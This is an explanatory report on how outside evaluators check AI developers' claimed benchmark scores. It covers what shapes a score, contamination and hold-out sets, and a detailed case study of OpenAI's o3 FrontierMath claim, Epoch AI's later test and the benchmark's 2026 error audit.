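# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models: how outsiders check a developer's claimed scores, and how long it takes

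## What a claimed score is and who can check it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, usually announces it with results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A claimed score is a result that the developer measured and published itself. In an independent evaluation, an organisation other than the developer, called an outside or third-party evaluator, runs the test itself. This may happen months after the claim. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that its model o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and four months passed before an outside test.

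Developers decide which results to announce and how to run the tests behind them. Vals AI, an evaluation company, writes in its statement of purpose, *About Vals*, that model builders often produce or run new benchmarks themselves, under conditions tuned to score well. Vals AI has a stake in this argument because it licenses test data to companies. But a second measurement is useful even if nobody tuned the conditions, because a benchmark percentage depends on many choices besides which model is tested.

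### What goes into a score

A score depends first on which problems were used, since testers often use only some of a benchmark's problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined index, uses a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in a science benchmark called CritPt v2, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A score on those 40 is not comparable with a score on all 70. The model version matters just as much, because several versions can share most of a name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results from others, tests only the version tuned to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and not the underlying Llama 3.1 405B.

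A score also depends on the model's settings. When Vals AI (2026) tested Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model with downloadable weights, it listed the settings the developer recommended: a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the answers are), up to 256,000 tokens of output, and a reasoning effort of 0.99. The score depends too on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and repeated turns during a test. Artificial Analysis lets models use tools in only six of the nine benchmarks in its index.

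Testers also choose how many attempts to allow and what counts as a correct answer. In the same index, a terminal task counts as solved if the finished work passes a set of automatic tests. For one set of exam questions, a second language model judges whether the answers match the official ones. A workflow task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail.

Two honest testers can get very different scores for the same model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a benchmark has 20 mathematics problems, and a model always solves 8 of them, solves another 8 on half of its attempts, and never solves the last 4. Ana gives the model one attempt at each problem. On average it solves 8 + 4 = 12, or 60%. But Ana's grading program accepts only a bare number, and on two of the problems it always solves, the model adds units, writing "7 cm" instead of "7". Ana therefore reports 50%. Ben gives the model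 four attempts at each problem, accepts answers with units, and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model has a 1/16 chance of failing all four attempts at a problem it solves half the time, so Ben can expect it to solve 8 + 8 × 15/16 = 15.5 problems, or 77.5%, which is 27.5 percentage points above Ana's score.

Ben's measure is called pass@4, where pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with k for any problem that the model solves only sometimes. A pass@1 score is closer to what a user who asks once will get, while a score with a large k is closer to what the model could do for someone able to pick out the right attempt. According to Vals AI's *Methodology*, the company runs Terminal-Bench, a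 set of tasks in a computer's command line, three times and averages the runs. This makes the estimate steadier but doesn't raise it the way counting the best of three attempts would.

Real discrepancies are harder to explain than Ana's and Ben's. For a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, the claimed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 65%. Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. It attributes the gap to settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

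### Problems the model has seen before

Treating a benchmark score as a measure of ability also assumes that the model had to work out the answers. Contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training or tuning data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. This can happen without bad faith, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text, which includes published test problems. Vals AI points to a less direct route through synthetic data, which is training material that other models generated. Epoch AI advises particular caution with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because developers have tuned many models on mathematical content that may overlap with it.

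The usual defence against models seeing a benchmark's problems or solutions before the test is a hold-out set, which the benchmark's owner keeps from developers. It may contain the problems themselves or only their solutions. For its own benchmarks, Vals AI publishes scores only from test sets that it keeps private. ARC Prize, a nonprofit with its own series of puzzle benchmarks, tests frontier models on tasks that it calls semi-private. They are only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send them to commercial models through an API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model and receives answers. ARC Prize requires model providers to agree to retain none of the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

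### Repeating the test or testing the claim

Someone who doubts Ben's 77.5% can check it in two ways. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls them "confirmation" and "robustness". Confirmation means examining whether the developer carried out its own assessment properly and whether the results support the conclusion. One form of confirmation is replication, in which the outsider runs the developer's test again. Robustness means examining the claim by a different method, which the outsider chooses. The Forum was writing about safety claims, such as a claim that a model cannot help much with building a biological weapon, and excluded general performance tests, but the distinction also applies to benchmark scores.

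Suppose Ben is the developer and Ana the outside evaluator. Her 50% does not refute his 77.5%, because she changed the number of attempts and the grading rule. To confirm his score, she would have to allow four attempts and accept answers that include units. If she still got 50%, Ben would need to explain the difference. He could have made an error, left out a setting, or tested a different version of the model. To test robustness, Ana might write 20 new problems of the same difficulty and run the model on them.

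Replication and testing on new problems each catch a fault that the other can miss. If the 20 original problems had been in the training data, Ana could replicate Ben's test exactly and get 77.5% again, because contamination would inflate both scores equally. Only the new problems would expose the contamination. But a low score on new problems could mean either that Ben's figure was wrong or that the new problems were harder. Ana would have to replicate his test to find out whether his figure was correct for the original problems.

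To replicate a score exactly, an outsider needs a nearly identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules from the developer, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges are often difficult to get. The Forum adds that assessors seldom rerun everything, and more commonly select results that are surprising, critical for safety, or close to a threshold that would trigger a decision.

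Most published outside scores fall between the two. When Vals AI runs a public benchmark, it uses the same problems as the developer but its own scaffold and settings, which it keeps the same for every model. This makes the models comparable with each other, but makes each score less comparable with the developer's claim. ARC Prize warns that self-reported and third-party scores often can't be compared directly because testers chose the problems and prompted the model differently. The Inkling test is closer to confirmation because it used the developer's recommended settings.

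### Who tests, and when they get the model

An outside evaluator needs little more than an account and a budget to test a model that is already public. Testing a model before its public release requires permission, called pre-release access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 and let them apply their own methods, which fits the Forum's definition of robustness testing.

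One of those teams came from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR prepared 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

Two government bodies also test unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently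 give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. These models suit tests of dangerous capabilities, but they can differ from the ones customers later use.

By their own accounts, seven of the best-known outside evaluators work as follows.

| Outside evaluator | What it tests | When it usually gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, science questions and coding, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond | Once it can run the model itself; it has no results of its own for models that stay inside a company |
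| Artificial Analysis | Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, combined in one index | Its methodology gives no timing |
| Vals AI | Professional tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and coding | Its methodology gives no timing |
| ARC Prize | Its own ARC-AGI puzzles and games, meant to measure learning and adaptation | Mostly after release; for models it tests earlier, it publishes within 30 days of release |
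| METR | Autonomous capabilities | Through partnerships with developers, sometimes before release; occasionally after release without them |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, influence on people | Before and after release |
| CAISI, at NIST (US) | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security | Before and after release |

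The evaluators with the firmest arrangements for early access mostly test for dangers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists verifying companies' claims, including claims about capabilities, among the purposes of outside testing. But the institute chooses tests for their bearing on serious harm, so it is unlikely to check a developer's headline result in mathematics or coding. Those results are checked mainly by the first four organisations in the table, and of those only ARC Prize has a stated policy for unreleased models.

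These bodies also use each other's work. Since July 2026, Vals AI has supplied NIST with benchmarks for CAISI's tests of models before and after release, according to Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector*. The AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. A result with two organizations' names on it may therefore come from a single set of problems or a single run.

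Outside testers can also lose early access for reasons unrelated to testing. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported on 25 September that the White House had made this request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the administration had reversed the request.

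### How often a claim comes with an outside check

None of these organisations tries to cover every model. Epoch AI prioritises leading releases from the main developers. ARC Prize considers a model for its main ranking only if the model's commercial API brings in more than $10 million a month, and it spends no more than $10,000 on a run. Outside checks seem to be uncommon for models further from the frontier.

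*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) gives the best available count of how often developers' reports include third-party evaluation. It took a random sample of 40 technical reports that developers published when they released open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Eight of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party. The sample goes back to 2020, but the share was no higher among the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026, two of which included one.

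No human has yet checked the coding behind these figures. Two language models read and coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements, although a script did verify that each supporting quotation exists. The two coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a report had third-party evaluation. The category is also broad. The report on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, counts because it mentions an independent human evaluation, which is not the same as an outsider rerunning its benchmarks. The study can also miss outside checks, because it covers only what the reports themselves contain. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release, and a check that came a month later would not be counted. The figure of eight in 40 therefore measures only how often an outside check appeared alongside the claim, and only for open-weight models.

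Türkoğlu also looked at the scores that developers print for rival models. Twenty-two of the 40 reports took some or all of these scores from other reports. Sometimes developers have to do this because they cannot run the rival model, but the copied scores may come from a different test setup. If a developer compares its own model's pass@4 score with a rival's published pass@1 score, its apparent lead may come entirely from the extra attempts. In eight reports, developers avoided this problem by rerunning the comparison models under one setup. Mistral 7B's developer, for example, ran every comparison model through its own evaluation software, so readers at least know where each number came from.

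## OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath and the four months before it was checked

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark's main selling point was that models could not have been trained on its problems, which more than 60 mathematicians had written for it. The best models of the time solved about 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced a score above 25% for o3, which was not yet publicly available.

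### The claim and the footnote

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got "over 25%" in the company's own tests, "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training. OpenAI's chart put o3 at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The December results also included a much lower figure for o3, of 10% or less. Chen's 25% was the top of a range and depended on the computing settings.

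On the same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper with a new line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not disclose there that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. It explained the timing a month later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

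### The January dispute

The arrangement became a public dispute in mid-January 2025, after a forum post reported that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder, they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. By 21 January, Fortune (2025) had called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

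People were angry partly because the contributors had not been able to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. Epoch AI conceded that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the project, and that it had not done so systematically. The dispute also concerned the 25% score, because OpenAI's access to the solutions made contamination possible. OpenAI could also have tested successive versions of o3 on the problems and kept whichever did best, which would have inflated the score even without training on the problems.

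Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. This was weak protection, because outsiders cannot inspect a verbal agreement and this one did not cover using the problems to steer development. An OpenAI researcher then denied that the company had used the problems for either purpose. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, who kept a dated summary of the exchange, had recorded the denial by 24 January. The researcher said OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If that is accurate, OpenAI's access to the problems did not inflate the score. But this is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and a test on problems whose solutions it lacked would have been better evidence.

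Epoch AI's staff gave conflicting accounts of whether a hold-out set existed. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a hold-out set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which implied that the set was ready for use. By 19 January, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had pointed out that it did not yet exist. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" using the hold-out set, which was still in development.

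In its clarification, which came out by 24 January, Epoch AI confirmed Glazer's account of the work, saying that it was still "finalizing" a set of 50 problems. It also corrected Besiroglu's description of the set as unseen by OpenAI, which would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its score, and for at least a month afterwards, Epoch AI had no finished set of the kind that Glazer considered necessary for checking it.

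### The same gap in a smaller model

While that work went on, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, and more than 28% of those in the hardest of the benchmark's three tiers, when its reasoning effort was set to high and it could run Python code. OpenAI called these numbers provisional.

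Epoch AI ran o3-mini at high effort and got 11%. The result was public by the middle of March, at most about six weeks after OpenAI's claim. Outsiders could use o3-mini from the day OpenAI announced its score, but Epoch AI was still assembling its problems. The private set of 290 it later used for o3 is dated 28 February 2025.

### From the claim to the April result

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April (Epoch AI, *o3*). Two days later, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for o3. It had tested o4-mini, which was released alongside o3, at the same time, and *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that o4-mini scored 15% to 19%. The older o3-mini also scored slightly higher than o3.

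| Date | Event | Days since the o3 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI claims over 25% for o3 | 0 |
| 19 January 2025 | Glazer says the hold-out set does not yet exist | 30 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini and claims over 32% for it | 42 |
| 28 February 2025 | Date of Epoch AI's completed private set | 70 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 117 |
| 18 April 2025 | Epoch AI publishes a score of about 10% for o3 | 119 |

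Epoch AI's result came 119 days after OpenAI's claim but only two days after o3's release, so running the test accounted for very little of the delay. By April, Epoch AI had its problems and software ready and had practiced on other models, but it did not have o3 until the release.

For the first 70 days, Epoch AI lacked both access to the model and a finished test. If OpenAI had provided the December model immediately, Epoch AI could have run it on the existing problems, but that would not have met Glazer's standard for vouching for the score. A check that did was unlikely before the end of February. For the next 47 days, the test was complete but Epoch AI still had no access to the model. Finishing the hold-out set earlier would have shortened the wait only if OpenAI had also given access earlier.

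OpenAI was able to give outsiders early access to o3, since it invited ARC Prize, the nonprofit with the puzzle benchmarks, to test the December version and present the scores during the same series of announcements. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives those scores as 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted, on the semi-private set of its first benchmark. The public therefore received an outside measurement of o3 on ARC-AGI with the announcement, but only OpenAI's own number on FrontierMath.

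### Why 25% became 10%

Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page that also covers the easier tiers, that it took no part in OpenAI's runs. It suggests that the results may have differed because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems. OpenAI gave a further explanation, that the two tests were of different models.

That explanation has the strongest support. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was not the December model, and that the product did not offer the December level of computing. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released model more cost-efficient and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. Companies have an obvious interest in giving such explanations after a low score, but ARC Prize also measured a drop. On the semi-private puzzles where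 the December model had scored 76% and 88%, the public o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

It is impossible to say how much of the drop came from changes to the model and how much from less computing. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December model had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the public model had no direct training on it. This difference may explain some of the drop. At high effort, the public o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its ranking because the tasks answered first tended to be easier.

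There is separate evidence that the amount of computing a model uses greatly affects its score. Chen mentioned computing when he made the claim, and ARC Prize saw the December model gain 12 points when it lifted the limits. Epoch AI's own test allowed relatively little. In November 2025 it raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The limit is now 1,000,000, which implies that o3 was tested with a limit of about 100,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

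Extra computing can also take the form of extra attempts. Epoch AI later ran ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web, 16 times on FrontierMath. It solved 27% of the problems on one attempt and 49% at least once in 16. A difference that large could account for the whole gap in o3's scores, but OpenAI did not say in its December announcement how many attempts it used to reach 25%.

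OpenAI claimed 32% for o3-mini on the day it released the model, so a switch of models between claim and test is a much less likely explanation than it is for o3. The gap was still 21 points, wider than o3's 15. The Python tool cannot explain it, since Epoch AI's set-up also lets models run Python. Simple repeated attempts cannot explain it either, since OpenAI's figure was for first attempts. Glazer saw the reasoning that o3-mini produced in OpenAI's high-scoring run and said it was extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes and backtracking. That again points to more computing as the cause, perhaps together with a scaffold that let the model make use of it.

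The best evidence of how much a scaffold alone can matter comes from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 39% on it with a scaffold that anyone can download and 61% with an internal one built to get the most out of the model. If OpenAI's scaffold for mathematics was similarly effective, it could have added many points to both FrontierMath scores. It is not known whether OpenAI used such a scaffold for o3 in December.

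The change of problems is the weakest of the four explanations. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's results may come from a version of FrontierMath dated 26 November 2024, with 180 problems, where its own test had 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 solved. Suppose that Epoch AI kept all 180 and added 110 more, and that o3 would have failed every one of the additions. It would still have solved 45 of 290, or 16%. Epoch AI did take ten problems out of the private set to publish them. If all ten had been among the 45, the score would fall to 35 of 290, or 12%. So even a string of very unlikely assumptions doesn't quite bring 25% down to 10%. (This does assume that the later set kept the earlier problems more or less intact.)

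The o3-mini figures are evidence against this explanation too. If the model had scored well because OpenAI's selection was full of easy problems, it should have done badly on the hardest tier, but OpenAI reported 28% there, not far below the overall 32%.

The April result is mild evidence against the suspicion, raised in January, that the released o3 had trained on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have solved far more than a tenth. But the December model was a different one, and the April result doesn't show whether that model had trained on the answers. The higher December score is best explained by a different model using much more computing, with some help from the scaffold and a little from the choice of problems. Chance could add a few points at most. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much each cause contributed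 to the 15-point difference.

### What the April test settled

Epoch AI measured how well the publicly released o3 did on FrontierMath and publicly described its test conditions. Anyone who had read the December announcement and expected the product to solve a quarter of the problems in ordinary use now had good reason to lower that expectation. The result also agreed with the lower of OpenAI's two December figures.

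Epoch AI's test neither confirmed nor refuted the 25% score. A replication in the sense of the previous section would have needed the December model, OpenAI's scaffold and computing settings, and the same 180 problems. Epoch AI's test used none of these. Because OpenAI released a different model under the name o3, only OpenAI has measured the 25% score.

The 10% score also turned out to depend heavily on the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath after an audit that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and five removals in the three tiers Epoch AI had used for o3. Scores rose "across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI now lists o3 at 33% on what appears to be this corrected set. If so, the released model scores above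 the 25% OpenAI claimed in December when it has corrected problems and ten times as many tokens. This makes the 25% seem more plausible than it did in April 2025, but it can't verify the claim, because OpenAI ran its test on the old, uncorrected problems.

The April figure was also not quite what Glazer had promised in January. It covered all 290 private problems, which were private only in that the public could not see them. OpenAI had every problem statement and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so only Epoch AI held the solutions to the other 53. Epoch AI appears never to have published o3's score on those 53 alone. At a rate of 10%, o3 would have solved about five of them, which is too few for a precise estimate, but a score far below its score on the other 237 would still have been a warning sign.

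Epoch AI has published such comparisons for later models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems in the first three tiers and 52% of the rest, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. On Tier 4, a later set of 48 harder private problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen, and 5 of the other 28, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both models came out well after the o3 dispute, so their results cannot replace the missing o3 figure.

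## How Epoch AI built and corrected FrontierMath's hold-out set

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI after Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI later funded an expansion of 50 harder problems. Epoch AI keeps the hold-out set wholly or partly from OpenAI. The set has the same kind of authors and the same format as the rest, and probably a similar rate of mistakes. In 2026, that rate turned out to be far higher than Epoch AI had believed.

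### Recruiting and paying mathematicians

Epoch AI's job advert *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* sought people to write unpublished mathematics problems for a new benchmark that followed a pilot. The project is very similar to FrontierMath, though the advert does not name it. Epoch AI wanted people with a doctorate in mathematics or equivalent knowledge, who could write Python and had solved hard problems that need a computer. It expected a full-time author to contribute 30 to 100 questions and the whole set to take four to six months.

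Epoch AI offered authors $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 for each acceptable question, depending on difficulty. Based on the pilot, it expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month, roughly four-fifths of it from question fees. Authors also had to review each other's questions for originality, difficulty and correctness before any went into the benchmark. Epoch AI called this review essential to a low error rate, but the advert listed no fee for finding mistakes in others' questions, so reviewing took time away from writing questions that earned fees.

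FrontierMath's total cost is uncertain. A LessWrong user, flying buttress, combined figures from two job adverts to estimate it at $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, but that number comes from Epoch AI's advert for a *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, who would lead a project that Epoch AI described as separate from FrontierMath. With 300 problems and the other assumptions unchanged, the range falls to roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. This range still relies on the forum user's other assumptions and excludes the 50 harder problems.

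### Keeping the problems off the internet

To keep developers from collecting new problems as training text, Epoch AI told authors to avoid any platform that could store questions or answers on someone else's servers, such as Slack, Discord and Google Drive. The rules for the harder problems were stricter. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that authors signed a non-disclosure agreement and could discuss the work only through the encrypted messaging app Signal. The concern was that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it.

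These rules protect against accidental contamination. They could not protect against a developer that received the problems under contract, as OpenAI did.

### Difficulty tiers and public samples

Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath's problems into four tiers. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

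Twelve problems are public, ten from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4. Epoch AI says the best way to understand how the test works is to read the logs of models' attempts at these problems. Outsiders can see the format and style from them, but twelve problems are too few to estimate how many of the private ones contain errors.

### Answers that a program can check

Each problem has a definite final answer, often a whole number and sometimes a symbolic expression. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing answer scores zero. Nobody has to read the model's reasoning, so Epoch AI can grade hundreds of attempts without paying a mathematician to check each one.

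Authors also have to make the answers hard to guess. One public problem, as first worded, has the answer 281718171540. Epoch AI notes in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) that guessing numbers at random would score about 0%. A model that gets an answer right after many attempts has therefore almost certainly not done so by luck.

The format leaves out proofs, which are most of what research mathematicians produce, and requires authors to turn a research question into something with a computable result. A model can also reach the right number without doing the work the author had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reported that the problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as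 cheating. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web because the problems are not public and looking up papers is allowed. But a hold-out set can withhold only the problem and its solution, not a published theorem that makes the problem easy.

Requiring an exact answer also makes the benchmark sensitive to small errors by problem writers. If a writer drops a factor of two in a derivation, the official answer is wrong, and the grading program will reject every correct answer.

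### Choosing Tier 4 problems that o4-mini could not solve

While Epoch AI was still collecting problems for Tier 4, it tested candidates on OpenAI's o4-mini and offered the author $7,500 for each one the model failed to solve. If all 50 problems earned the reward, they cost $375,000, more than the $90,000 to $300,000 that 300 questions would have cost at the advertised fees.

To complete the set, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend in May 2025 and asked each to bring a problem that relied on a technique from their own research. The mathematicians then worked with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for current models, and a panel of judges from several branches of mathematics assessed the results. After two days of working in groups of six, the mathematicians had ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. Ken Ono, a University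 of Virginia mathematician who helped lead the meeting and also consults for Epoch AI, told Scientific American that he had posed what he considered a good PhD-level question, which the model solved in about ten minutes.

Choosing problems that a model fails makes Tier 4 an unfair test of o4-mini, and perhaps of closely related models, because the problem writers were paid to find that model's weaknesses. It can also let in problems whose official answers are wrong. A model that solves such a problem correctly appears to fail, so the problem looks suitably hard until someone checks the derivation.

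### What OpenAI has and what Epoch AI withholds

The first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems. Epoch AI divided them as follows.

| Version 1 problems | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public samples | 10 | 2 |
| Private, and OpenAI has the problem and its solution | 237 | 28 |
| Private, and OpenAI has the problem but not its solution | 53 | 0 |
| Private, and OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |
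| Total | 300 | 50 |

The contract lets Epoch AI test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The whole private set therefore works as a hold-out set for Anthropic, Google and every other developer, and the division of the problems matters only for OpenAI's own models.

Withholding a solution is much weaker protection than withholding the problem, because a developer that has the problem can try to solve it. It could hire mathematicians to do so. At two working days per problem, 53 problems would take one person about five months, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. It could also run its own model many times on each problem and look for an answer that recurs. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 on a single attempt,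 but 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Because the answers are so hard to guess, two runs that agree are more likely to be right than to have made the same mistake. The developer could then train a later model on the answers it found.

Knowing the problems can help a developer even if nobody works out the answers. The developer could see which branches of mathematics come up and collect more training material on them, or look for papers like the 2011 preprint. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to train o3 or to guide its development, but withholding the solutions would not have prevented it from doing so.

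Withholding solutions has some value because a model cannot memorise official answers that its developer never received, and the developer cannot calculate its own score on those problems. For example, OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers.

The 20 fully withheld problems in Tier 4 give better protection, at least until Epoch AI first sends them to an OpenAI model. But because there are only 20, each is worth five percentage points of the score.

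### The audit behind version 2

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that about 7% of the problems had errors. An error could be a statement ambiguous enough to invalidate the problem, a wrong official answer, or a fault in the script that checked answers. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it cautiously assumed an error rate of 10% in its calculations.

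Meanwhile, models were beginning to expose mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and from four configurations of GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected problem. It also found a mistake in the wording of the public problem with the twelve-digit answer, which several models had been solving exactly as written.

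On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, six times the first estimate. The percentages and private totals below are calculated from the changes given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

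| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Private problems in version 2 | 285 | 41 | 326 |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 but less than 2% of those in the other tiers, even though Tier 4 did not have more errors. Harder problems may be harder to repair, since correcting one can mean redoing a small piece of research.

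Peer review missed so much partly because checking problems by hand takes a lot of time and expertise. To be certain of an answer, a reviewer has to solve the problem independently. At one day each, 350 problems would take a mathematician more than a working year, and few mathematicians could handle every field. A reviewer with less time can only read the author's solution and see whether it looks right.

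Early models were little help in finding errors in the official answers. The best of them solved 2% of the problems, so a correct answer that the grader rejected was rare and looked like another failure. By 2026, models could solve a large share of the benchmark, so when several strong models agreed on a different answer, that was a good reason to recheck the official one. The January corrections show how this can work for a few problems, and a program can make the same comparison for all 350.

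Comparing models' answers with the official ones misses an error when the models misread an ambiguous problem in the same way as its author, because the answers match and nobody has a reason to check. The comparison therefore mostly finds errors whose correction raises models' scores. Epoch AI's human reviewers could reject false alarms, but they were less likely to find an error that no model had flagged, so the true error rate in version 1 may have been somewhat above 42%.

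### How scores moved, and what version 1 results are still worth

Epoch AI found that scores rose while rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, whichever model gave them. Version 1 results are therefore mostly safe for judging whether one model was better than another, but not for judging how much of the benchmark a model could solve.

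If a third of the problems in version 1 had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that they had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. It estimated that those models would not exceed 70% however many times they were run. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The audit removes most of the support for that conclusion, because the faulty problems alone would have limited scores to nearly the same level.

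Errors also limited the score a system could get on Tier 4. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a record for Google's system of that name, a research assistant made up of AI agents. Epoch AI had tested it on version 1, with no limit on computing, and it solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. If each of the 19 errors in the tier made a problem impossible to get right, only 29 to 31 of the private problems were solvable, and the system solved about three-quarters of those.

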